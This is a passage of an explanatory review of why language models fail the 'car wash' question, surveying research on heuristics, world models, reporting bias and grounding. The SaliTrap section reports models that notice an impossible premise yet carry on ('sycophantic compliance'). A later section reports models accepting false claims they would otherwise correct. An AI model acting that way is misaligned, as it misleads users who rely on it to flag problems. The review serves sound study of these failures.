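Arithmetic is a better understood example of many small cues combining into an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They found *neurons*, individual units in the network, that each responded to a simple pattern, rather than a step-by-step method like the column subtraction a child might use. One neuron in Meta's Llama3-8B became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Together, these neurons could identify 158 as the answer, though none did so alone.

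Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. They sorted 91% of these neurons into types by the patterns the neurons responded to. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted that type's pattern, and by less on others. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They note that they defined the types themselves, and that a model that reads each number as a single token may be unable to work digit by digit as people do.

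Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found something similar when they asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. One way to get this right is to add the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale:

margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ −0.04

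The negative result means that 1.2 m is longer. A cruder method only compares the numbers and the units separately. Here those two comparisons give conflicting answers, because 110 is the larger number but a metre is the larger unit.

The researchers tested which method better predicted the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. When one length was no more than about 1.6 times the other, the correct margin explained 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the two crude cues explained 76%. Interventions on the model's hidden states also shifted its answers more effectively when they targeted the number and unit differences than when they targeted the alternatives.

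This is useful evidence for the car wash case because it distinguishes adding cues from making mistakes. For lengths, adding the two differences is correct, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the errors to the crudeness of the cues. In the car wash case, the mistake is weighing distance against the constraint at all, since even an accurate distance should not change the answer.

### A map of Manhattan

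If language models rely on surface cues, they should predict well in familiar cases without a coherent model of the world, but fail in unfamiliar ones. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The turn they rated most likely was legal almost every time.

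The researchers argue that this is a weak test, using the example of a version of Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If the columns are 1,000 rows high and the game continues until they are full, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the state of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used a more demanding test. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations. A perfect model would score 1. A network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random journeys scored 0.50. When they tried to reconstruct a map from the journeys of the network trained on random journeys, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. When they forced the network trained on shortest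 routes to take the legal turn it rated least likely one time in ten, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 6%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the network trained on random journeys, despite what looked like strong evidence that the networks had no proper map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its hidden states with at least 90% accuracy. The network also used this information. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection near the destination, the network usually chose the turn that would have been right from there.

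Beckmann and colleagues also explain why a network with a good map made such strange journeys. The network stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When it was late in a long journey but still far from the destination, the signal for its current position weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could take over. The network then chose a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked from the earlier test, the hidden states correctly encoded the shared intersection, even though the network had failed the test on 94 of those pairs.

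The original conclusion still looks right for the networks trained on shortest routes. In the network trained only on such routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Random journeys include many turns that shortest routes leave out, so training on them does more to push a network toward learning the whole map. Ordinary writing may be more like the shortest routes, because people rarely describe walking to a car wash and finding that they have left the car at home.

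### Orbits and chess

A network can also predict planetary motion accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned to predict the force easily.

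The formula that best described the network's force predictions changed with the sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found a milder version of this in Othello, where the board that a trained network reported was often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

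In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the orbit result to the network's design. The original network had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A network given many earlier positions learned to fit an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done, while one given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws because it has a different but coherent model. This provides only limited reassurance about language models, though, because they also process numbers as tokens and have access to long stretches of earlier text.

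*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) deliberately looked for failures in 24 networks trained on lists of chess moves. The best network made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Each network then played against an opponent that always moved legally but chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every network eventually made an illegal move. A network trained on 16 million human games did so in about 39% of games with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

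That standard is strict, because a single illegal move counts as failure. But the dependence on familiar openings is what we would expect if the network had learned common patterns without fully learning the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the networks' last layer. A different opponent, which tried to make the probe misread the board, was much less successful at provoking illegal moves. When it succeeded against the networks trained on the largest collections of games, the move was usually illegal even on the board as the probe read it. The network therefore had the information needed to reject the move but didn't use it. This fits better with the view that models can represent a constraint without applying it than with the surface-cue view, which doesn't require the information to be there at all.

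### What the distance curves leave open

Li, Zhang and colleagues' results rule out the simplest version of the surface-cue view, in which only distance matters. Every model was more inclined to recommend driving to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so every model responded to some difference between the two questions, but the curves don't show which one. The car wash question mentions a car and washing, and the task it describes also requires the car to be there. The word "car" might make "drive" more likely even if the model doesn't represent why the car is needed. Separating these explanations requires pairs of questions that differ in the constraint and in almost nothing else.

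The slope of the car wash curve also doesn't show that a model has missed the constraint. Even a person who understood the question might be a little less sure about driving 10 metres than 10 kilometres, since someone asking about so short a trip may already have the car there. A preference for walking is better evidence, although a model could also prefer walking because it represents the car's location but gives it too little weight.

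A network could produce the same curve by adding up word associations or by representing the whole scene and then giving the distance too much weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore say their findings describe behaviour, not mechanism. They also measured the answer before the model had written any reasoning, so the curves show something closer to a first reaction than to considered advice.

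## The case that models know the hidden constraint but fail to apply it

Some researchers think that language models have learned that a car wash only cleans the cars that customers bring, and will state this if asked, but don't apply it when a question looks like a choice about distance.

This view is largely compatible with the surface-cue view, because a salient cue may be what keeps the model from using the fact. But it also claims that the model has the fact. That matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, since the model would only need to use the fact, not learn it. Li, Krishnan and Padman, who looked for the constraint in hidden states, call the failure "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". Most of the other evidence comes from models' answers, where a model states a fact in one setting and ignores it in another.

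### Competence and performance

The view borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) traces it to Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. *Competence* is a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and *performance* is how the speaker uses that knowledge in practice. If a tired speaker loses track of a long sentence and gives a plural subject a singular verb, that is an error of performance, because the speaker still knows the rule and would probably spot the mistake on reading the sentence back.

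People's answers to the car wash question show a similar gap. More than a quarter of respondents in Rapidata's poll chose walking, though few of them could have believed that a car wash would clean a car left at home.

Tests of grammar and meaning show a gap between what language models represent internally and how they answer. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that readings of the models' internal states gave better results on these tests than the models' answers did. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers but barely changed the internal readings.

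In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) use "competence" differently. They distinguish *formal* competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional* competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, social understanding and keeping track of a situation. The two are separable in people. Some patients with severe aphasia have lost almost all their language but can still play chess and do arithmetic.

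Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models up to GPT-4 had largely mastered formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy. In one of their examples, a model's output includes a sentence saying that Arthur doesn't own a dog, followed by one saying that the dog is brown. Both sentences are grammatical, but together they don't describe a possible situation. By this account, "walk" is a fluent answer from a system that is weak at tracking situations, so the error would reflect a gap in competence rather than a slip in performance.

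### Walking to return a rental car

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) claims that models know the hidden constraint. The benchmark has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, one of which, "implicit physical constraint", consists of questions like the car wash one. In one, somebody has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. In another, somebody needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail.

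Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40.0% on this category, which tied for the lowest score among the 20 categories. GPT-4o and its smaller version got every answer wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 73%. The sample is small because the category has only five questions. Tang reports asking each question ten times, but the published totals correspond to three times each, so 73% means 11 right answers out of 15.

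Tang argues that models follow the usual link between short distances and walking even though they "know" that a car must be present for a wash or a repair. The scores support the claim about the link better than the claim about knowledge, because Tang didn't test whether the models could state the facts on their own. Tang also cites Mahowald and colleagues in support, but they say that models have only a partial knowledge of the world and a partial ability to track a situation.

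### Requests that nobody could carry out

Wu and colleagues tested whether models lack the relevant knowledge or have it but don't use it. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests, originally in Chinese, for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible. The requests include about six numbers each on average, which make them look like ordinary planning problems.

| Kind of trap | Requests | Example | Why it can't work |
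|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying 300 kg of sand in an open funnel | The sand runs out of the bottom |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field | The field disturbs the needle |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark in an exam already taken | Later study can't change a past result |
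| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | The tokens aren't legal tender |

In the funnel request, each load is at most 8 kg and each trip costs 8 yuan. A model that accepts the premise can work out that the job takes 38 trips and costs 304 yuan. The correct response is to point out that the funnel won't hold the sand.

SaliTrap differs from the car wash question, where one of the two options works, because the model has to challenge the request itself. A model might fail because it misses the constraint or because it tends not to contradict the person asking.

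A language model acting as judge sorted the answers mainly by when they first showed awareness of the problem:

- The answer identifies the problem at once and declines to carry out the task. Wu and colleagues call this a *strict pass*, and the share of all requests that end this way is the *trap avoidance rate*.
- The answer identifies the problem early but carries out the task anyway. They call this *sycophantic compliance*.
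- The answer gets absorbed in the numbers and notices the problem only later.
- The answer never notices the problem.

A fifth label covered the rare answers that refused without showing any understanding of why.

The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%, eight models avoided fewer than 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Missing prerequisites were the hardest kind of trap overall, although GPT-5.5 did better on them than on any other kind. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30.3% of the missing prerequisites, compared with 63.1% of the rule mismatches. All 12 models failed the same 207 requests.

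Models also avoided traps less often when requests contained more figures, and this held within each kind of trap. This is consistent with salient details crowding out the constraint, though requests with more figures may also have been harder in other ways.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

The most striking figures in the study are for compliance after recognition, which was 86.2% for GLM-5.1 and 81.8% for Kimi-K2. They seem to show that these models usually go ahead even when they have seen that the task is impossible. But Wu and colleagues calculate the figure as

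compliance after recognition = early / (early + late)

where "early" counts the answers that noticed the problem early and carried on, and "late" counts those that noticed it only after getting absorbed in the numbers. The formula leaves out every answer that noticed the problem and declined. A model that recognised 100 traps, declined 98 of the tasks and carried out the other two after an early warning would score 100%.

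Adding the avoided traps to the denominator better shows what models do once they notice the constraint. The last two columns below follow from the first three.

| Model | Avoided | Noticed early, carried on | Published compliance figure | Noticed at any point | Carried on, as share of all noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 80% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 68.2% | 77% | 28% |
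| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 86.2% | 78% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 48.0% | 57% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 66.4% | 45% | 53% |

The corrected figures are lower, but they are still some of the best evidence for this view. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided twice as many traps as GLM-5.1 even though the two noticed the problem about equally often, so they differed mostly in what they did after noticing it.

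Some of this "compliance" may be less serious than it sounds. An answer could warn that sand will run out of the funnel, then calculate the number of trips in case the person finds a way to plug it. Under its instructions, the judge would probably count that as compliance, even though the answer had warned the person about the problem.

### Asking again

Wu and colleagues then took the answers that had noticed the trap early and carried on, and questioned the models again in three ways:

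- A *mild hint* came before the original request. It warned that the task might contain an impossible premise and told the model to start by judging whether the task was feasible.
- An *explicit warning* came before the original request. It announced that the question was a trap with an impossible premise, and told the model to find and explain it.
- A *bare question* replaced the request. It gave a one-sentence statement of the impossibility and asked whether that statement was realistic, and why.

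The recovery rate is the share of these answers that became strict passes.

| Way of asking | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild hint | 98.8% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| Explicit warning | 98.9% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Bare question | 96.5% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models knew about the constraint all along and that the framing of the task suppressed this knowledge. There is little doubt about this for the answers in their experiment, since each had already mentioned the problem. But the experiment didn't cover answers that never mention the problem, so it doesn't show whether models have the knowledge in those cases too. The answers it covered made up about three-fifths of GLM-5.1's failures, but only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's.

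The second and third ways of asking also reveal much of the answer. A model that has just been told that a request contains an impossible premise only has to find it. The bare question even includes the impossibility, so a model could pass largely by agreeing with it. Wu and colleagues didn't ask the same questions about possible tasks, such as moving sand in a bucket, so a model that called everything impossible would have done just as well.

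The mild hint is the fairest of the three because it leaves open whether anything is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 failed more often with this hint than with the other two, and still didn't give a strict pass in about 40% of cases.

### How the traps were chosen

The avoidance rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, and Wu and colleagues don't present them that way. They started with expert-written examples and had language models generate and rewrite many more. They tested the candidates on a rotating group of four models and kept requests that made a model fail. If a model avoided the trap in a natural-sounding request, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the request to hide the trap better.

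All four models in that group, including Claude Opus 4.7, were among the 12 in the final test. Selecting requests that they had failed would tend to lower their scores. But Claude Opus 4.7 also judged answers during the benchmark's construction, which may have favoured the kind of response it rates highly. The ranking is therefore hard to interpret.

Models do far better on questions that nobody selected for difficulty. Li, Zhang and colleagues fixed a set of 100 everyday scenarios before showing any of them to a model they were testing. When the hidden constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that respected it in 100% of trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. On SaliTrap, the same two models avoided 44.5% and 14.4% of traps. Part of the difference comes from the format, since Li, Zhang and colleagues offered two actions, one of which always worked.

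### False claims inside ordinary tasks

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, made a fairer comparison between what a model can do and what it does. They used 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One request was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car reached customers in 2012. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received this request alone, it corrected the date. When the same request also mentioned a literature review, specified a format and included an instruction to stick to the outline, the model accepted 2008 and described the launch.

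The short version of the request contains no hint that anything is wrong, so a model that corrects the false claim has both recalled the fact and seen that it matters. SaliTrap's bare question doesn't test whether the model sees that the fact matters. Eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the false claims in the short requests. Each model later accepted some of the claims it had corrected when they appeared in a longer request, from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

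Those rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten longer versions of each request and counted the request as a failure if the model failed on any of them. They also tested six of the models with the extra elements combined but without this way of counting. The models then stated between 4% and 60% of the false claims as fact (30% for GPT-5.1), compared with 0% to 5% in the short form.

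Chen and colleagues found that adding only the user's background and purpose raised models' acceptance of false statements by an average of 0.4 percentage points, while a length limit raised it by 8.9 points and a suggestion to leave out extra commentary raised it by 10.1. A model that drops a correction after a request for no extra commentary is partly doing what the user wanted. The car wash question has no such instruction, and its difficulty comes from an unstated constraint rather than a false statement. The results show that models can withhold a fact they would otherwise volunteer, but the car wash failure may have a different cause.

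### Recalling a fact and seeing that it matters

How well this evidence supports the view depends on what counts as knowing the constraint. A car wash uses a lot of water, may close at night and cleans only cars that are brought to it. Someone deciding how to get there has to recognize that the last fact matters, and nothing in the question indicates this. If the ability to give practical advice includes picking out the relevant fact, then a model that needs help finding it lacks part of that ability, even if it can easily state the fact.

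People need reminders too, and we don't usually say that they lacked the knowledge. If someone sets off on foot for the car wash and stops when a neighbour asks "Have you got everything?", they clearly knew they needed the car, because the question doesn't mention it. If the neighbour had said "You can't wash a car that isn't there", their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they already knew.

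The same standard applies to language models. The question "Can a car wash clean a car that is still at home?" reveals the constraint, so a correct answer shows only that the model can recall it. The request "Plan my trip to get the car washed" requires the model to supply the constraint itself. If a model reliably included the car in that plan but still answered "walk" to the original question, it would clearly be failing to apply what it knows.

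## The case that text leaves out what everyone already knows

A language model may be able to state that a car must be at the car wash without having learned when that fact matters. The fourth view is that this weakness comes from the training text. People write for readers who know how car washes work, so they describe a visit to one without explaining why they brought the car. The training text therefore rarely states the fact, and almost never describes someone using it to choose between walking and driving.

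Text leaves things out for several reasons, and more text would help with only some of them. Writers omit some facts because they are obvious and others because they are dull. Some skills cannot be described at all. Nobody could write down everything that might matter for a single trip, because the list has no end.

### What speakers leave to their listeners

In "Logic and Conversation", a 1967 lecture published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate. Under his *maxim of quantity*, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. Someone who says "I'm getting the car washed, and it will be at the car wash at the time" breaks this maxim. The listener already knew the second part and may wonder why the speaker mentioned it.

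Gordon and Van Durme note in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that when one fact tends to imply another, writers who report the first usually leave out the second. Someone who calls a person a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but may well mention that the person was born in Egypt. Preconditions are especially likely to be left out because any report that an action succeeded already implies them, as "I had the car washed" implies that the car was there to be washed.

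Writers also leave out consequences. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) applies Grice's maxims to image captions and gives the example of a boy throwing a ball, where the caption is unlikely to add that the ball will fall. Answering the car wash question depends on knowing both what washing requires and where each way of travelling would leave the car.

### Murder, breathing and being on time

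People also prefer to write about what is unusual or important. Gordon and Van Durme call the resulting gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them *reporting bias*. They took phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006.

| More frequent in the text | Count | Less frequent in the text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
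| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| Plane crashes or accidents | 603,933 | Motorcycle crashes or accidents | 269,158 |

In 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes. A program that treated text as a fair sample of life would get the relative risk badly wrong. Similarly, Cyc, a large hand-built database of general knowledge, at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that period were famous.

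Gordon and Van Durme also list facts that text hardly ever states, perhaps because people learn them before they learn to talk. Two of these apply to the car wash example: an object can't be in two places at once, and going somewhere changes one's location.

### An invented count

A language model predicts best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that a collection of text contains 1,000 passages in which someone says that a place is close and then how they will get there. The numbers in this table are invented.

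| Purpose of the trip | "Walk" | "Drive" | Explains that the car must come along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errand | 950 | 30 | 0 |
| Having a car washed or repaired | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Something else at a car wash or garage, such as collecting a car | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 0 |

A model that went by distance alone would give "walk" a probability of 96%, and if it always guessed "walk", it would be right 960 times in 1,000. Noticing that a passage mentions a car wash or garage wouldn't improve its guesses, because those 20 passages are evenly split. To do better, it would have to distinguish the trips where the car needs attention, which would raise its score only to 968, a gain of eight correct guesses. None of the passages explains why those trips are an exception.

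The table may even overstate how often such cases appear in text. People who drive to a car wash have no need to justify driving, so they have little reason to mention that it is close.

However, real text collections are so large that one passage in a hundred could amount to many thousands of examples, and large models can learn rare exceptions. The count therefore explains why a model might learn the exception later and less firmly than the rule, but it doesn't show that the model can't learn it.

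### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars to that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Most cyclists can't describe what they do, and reading the description doesn't teach anyone to ride.

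Anyone can state the hidden constraint in the car wash question when asked, so it isn't tacit in this sense. But people may be unable to say how they pick it out so quickly from everything else they know about cars. If so, text can't describe that selection, and adding sentences about car wash procedures would do little to teach it.

### A list with no end

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty in 1969, when they tried to write down in logic what a program would need to know in order to act. They had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. To prove that one person could telephone another, for example, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that might change, a program could need up to *n* × *m* such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*.

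Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, connects the car wash question with the frame problem. The connection is close, because the objection to walking is that it leaves the car's location unchanged.

McCarthy later described the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of listing every precondition for an action. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars, which must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and someone can always think of another requirement. A trip to the car wash likewise requires that the car starts, the car wash is open and the water hasn't frozen. McCarthy proposed letting a program assume that nothing prevents the action unless it has information to the contrary.

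That assumption works for the opening hours but not for the location of the car. It is normal for the car to be at home, but walking is useless because it leaves the car there. An adviser therefore has to distinguish conditions that usually already hold from conditions that the chosen action must bring about.

Both problems arose for programs that reason from explicit statements. A neural network doesn't need a separate sentence for every fact, so the *n* × *m* count doesn't measure what it has to store. But it still has to find the condition that matters, and it gets little practice at this from text if writers mention conditions mainly when something has gone wrong.

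### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between language and what people use it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on text has one side of that relation and no way to work out the other.

In their illustration, two people are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful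 reply.

Today's assistants can give advice about bears, but the internet contains plenty of it, and the octopus had none to draw on. The car wash question was a fairer test when it first appeared, because hardly anyone had written down the answer. But answering "walk" doesn't prove that a system doesn't understand meaning, since many people gave the same answer in Rapidata's poll.

*Language writ large* (2025) is a recent version of the argument. It holds that people understand words through *sensorimotor grounding*, the connection between words and what people perceive and do, and that language models completely lack this grounding. It suggests that the models may succeed because of constraints inherent in language at very large scale. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) had already questioned this kind of argument, because researchers still disagree about how much grounding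 matters for meaning in humans. A lack of grounding therefore doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind, and the question becomes whether their behaviour measurably differs from people's.

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith formalized part of the dispute in 2021. They considered a learner that can find out only whether two expressions have the same value, as an assertion in a computer program might state. Such a learner can work out enough to behave as though it knew the meanings if every expression keeps its value wherever it appears, but if values can change with context, there are classes of languages for which no procedure can always succeed. In ordinary language, the values of many expressions, such as "my car" and "here", depend on context.

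However, the negative result rules out only a procedure that is guaranteed to work for every language in the class. A model could lack that guarantee and still interpret most English sentences correctly.

### What an omission gives away

If writers leave things out for a reason, a reader can learn from what is missing. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a version of this. It assumes that writers follow Grice's principles and that a language model has learned the exact probabilities of what they write. Those probabilities alone are then enough to recover which sentences follow from which others.

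Suppose that sentence x is "We had the car washed at the car wash" and sentence y is "The car was at the car wash." After x, the second sentence adds nothing. A writer who avoids redundancy should be as reluctant to add y after x as to write y twice. If "stop" means that the text ends there, then x entails y when

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

If x is instead "I walked to the car wash," the car's presence would be news, so writers would have more reason to mention it, and the left side would be larger. The difference between the two cases carries information about what washing a car requires, even if no writer ever explains it.

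When Merrill, Wu and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 2024, they could detect entailment better than chance, but the pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Entailed sentences were relatively more likely to follow, probably because real writers repeat themselves when they explain or summarise. The proof also covers only what a sentence entails. "I want to wash my car" doesn't entail that the car is at home, so a reader has to get the usual location from somewhere else.

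Gordon and Van Durme suggest further places to look for knowledge that text leaves unstated. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. In the same way, a joke about a man who walks to the car wash and then remembers the car implies that the car has to be there, although no sentence in the joke is mainly about that.

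*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) objects that many different situations can produce the same text, so the text doesn't determine which situation produced it, and more text may not fix this. This is true of any single request, but an adviser needs only the most likely situation, and large amounts of text can help identify it.

They also wrote the rules of a game in ordinary language, turned the rules into a simulator, and trained programs inside it. These programs won about 79% of their games, while language models that played from the text won 11%. The programs had the advantage of practice, so the gap doesn't show what text lacks. The written rules contained enough information to build the simulator, but the researchers had tried to leave nothing out, unlike people describing a trip to the car wash.

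### Green bananas

Researchers began testing language models for inherited reporting bias while the models were still small. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to human actions with how often people actually perform them. The models' estimates were more accurate than raw word counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. But the models overestimated how often rare events such as dying happen, and overall their estimates were less accurate than the counts. When the researchers prompted GPT-2 for what happened after a man turned on a tap, one continuation described his blood spraying everywhere.

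The best-known experiments concern colour. "Green banana" appears in text more than four times as often as "yellow banana", because writers seldom state a colour that readers already assume. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the usual colours of 521 objects and compared the ratings with the predictions of text-only models. For objects with one typical colour, the best model identified it correctly 42.9% of the time, slightly less often than simple word counts (43.9%). The models' predictions were also closer to the biased counts than to people's ratings.

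Paik and colleagues then trained probes to read the colours from the models' internal representations. The probes' predictions had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.64 for CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions, and 0.55 for the best text-only model. The researchers concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test on much larger text-only models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 got 82.3% of the single-colour objects right and the largest version of PaLM got 80.8%. Of the ten PaLM answers marked wrong in an error analysis, only one, a red picnic basket, was clearly a mistake. As the models grew, their answers got closer to human judgements but stopped getting closer to the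 word counts.

The banana's usual colour does appear in some texts, and a large enough model can learn to trust a statement about most bananas over many mentions of unusual ones. So the limit that Paik and colleagues described is not inherent in text, at least for colour. The car wash question is harder because a model has to supply the relevant fact without being asked for it.

### Adding pictures and video

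Developers train the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on images as well as text, and in some cases on sound and video. Some of the assistants that recommended walking in February 2026 had therefore already learned from pictures, which counts against the idea that adding pictures is enough to supply what text leaves out.

One reason may be that pictures usually come with captions, which have the same gaps as other writing. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the roughly two billion captions in LAION describe where things are relative to one another, and 0.2% describe what comes before or after the moment shown. In a family of models trained on LAION, increasing model size and the amount of data did not improve performance on questions about position or time.

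The title *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* overstates the results. Several commercial models from 2024, whose training data are unknown, scored above 90% on the questions about position, but the best score among them on negation was 64.7%.

In their most useful experiment, they asked people to caption 100 photographs under different instructions and counted how many captions included each kind of information.

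| Kind of information | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that ask for all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 14 |
| Number of objects | 23 | 39 |
| What is absent or untrue | 2 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 44 |

People can therefore supply much of what they normally leave out, if asked. This helps only when the person asking knows what is missing. Kamath and colleagues found that asking for one kind of information didn't bring out the others.

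*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares text-only models with versions further trained on images. It uses 1,400 questions about the senses and the body, such as whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. Across four matched pairs of models, training on images raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and people scored 86%.

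*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on images may help models apply what they already know about categories, without adding new facts. The researchers gave models written descriptions of scenes and asked questions about them. A description might mention a dog, while the question asked about a mammal. In six of seven pairs of models, the version trained on images did better, although the test contained no images. When the researchers asked about categories directly, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. This fits the view that models can have a fact without applying it.

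Video should be more informative than still pictures because it shows what actions do. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict the next piece of about seven million video clips, without captions. They then gave this model and an otherwise identical one the same training on images and text. The video-trained model scored 5.1 points higher on image tests and 2.9 points higher on video tests. On PIQA, a written test of everyday physical knowledge, it scored 72.2%, compared with 72.3% for the other model. But the clips contained only one frame every five seconds, so they left out much of the motion.

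In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on text and video. It predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a text-only model did, but predicted a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that more language data improved every kind of visual ability, while learning to generate images neither helped nor hurt other abilities.

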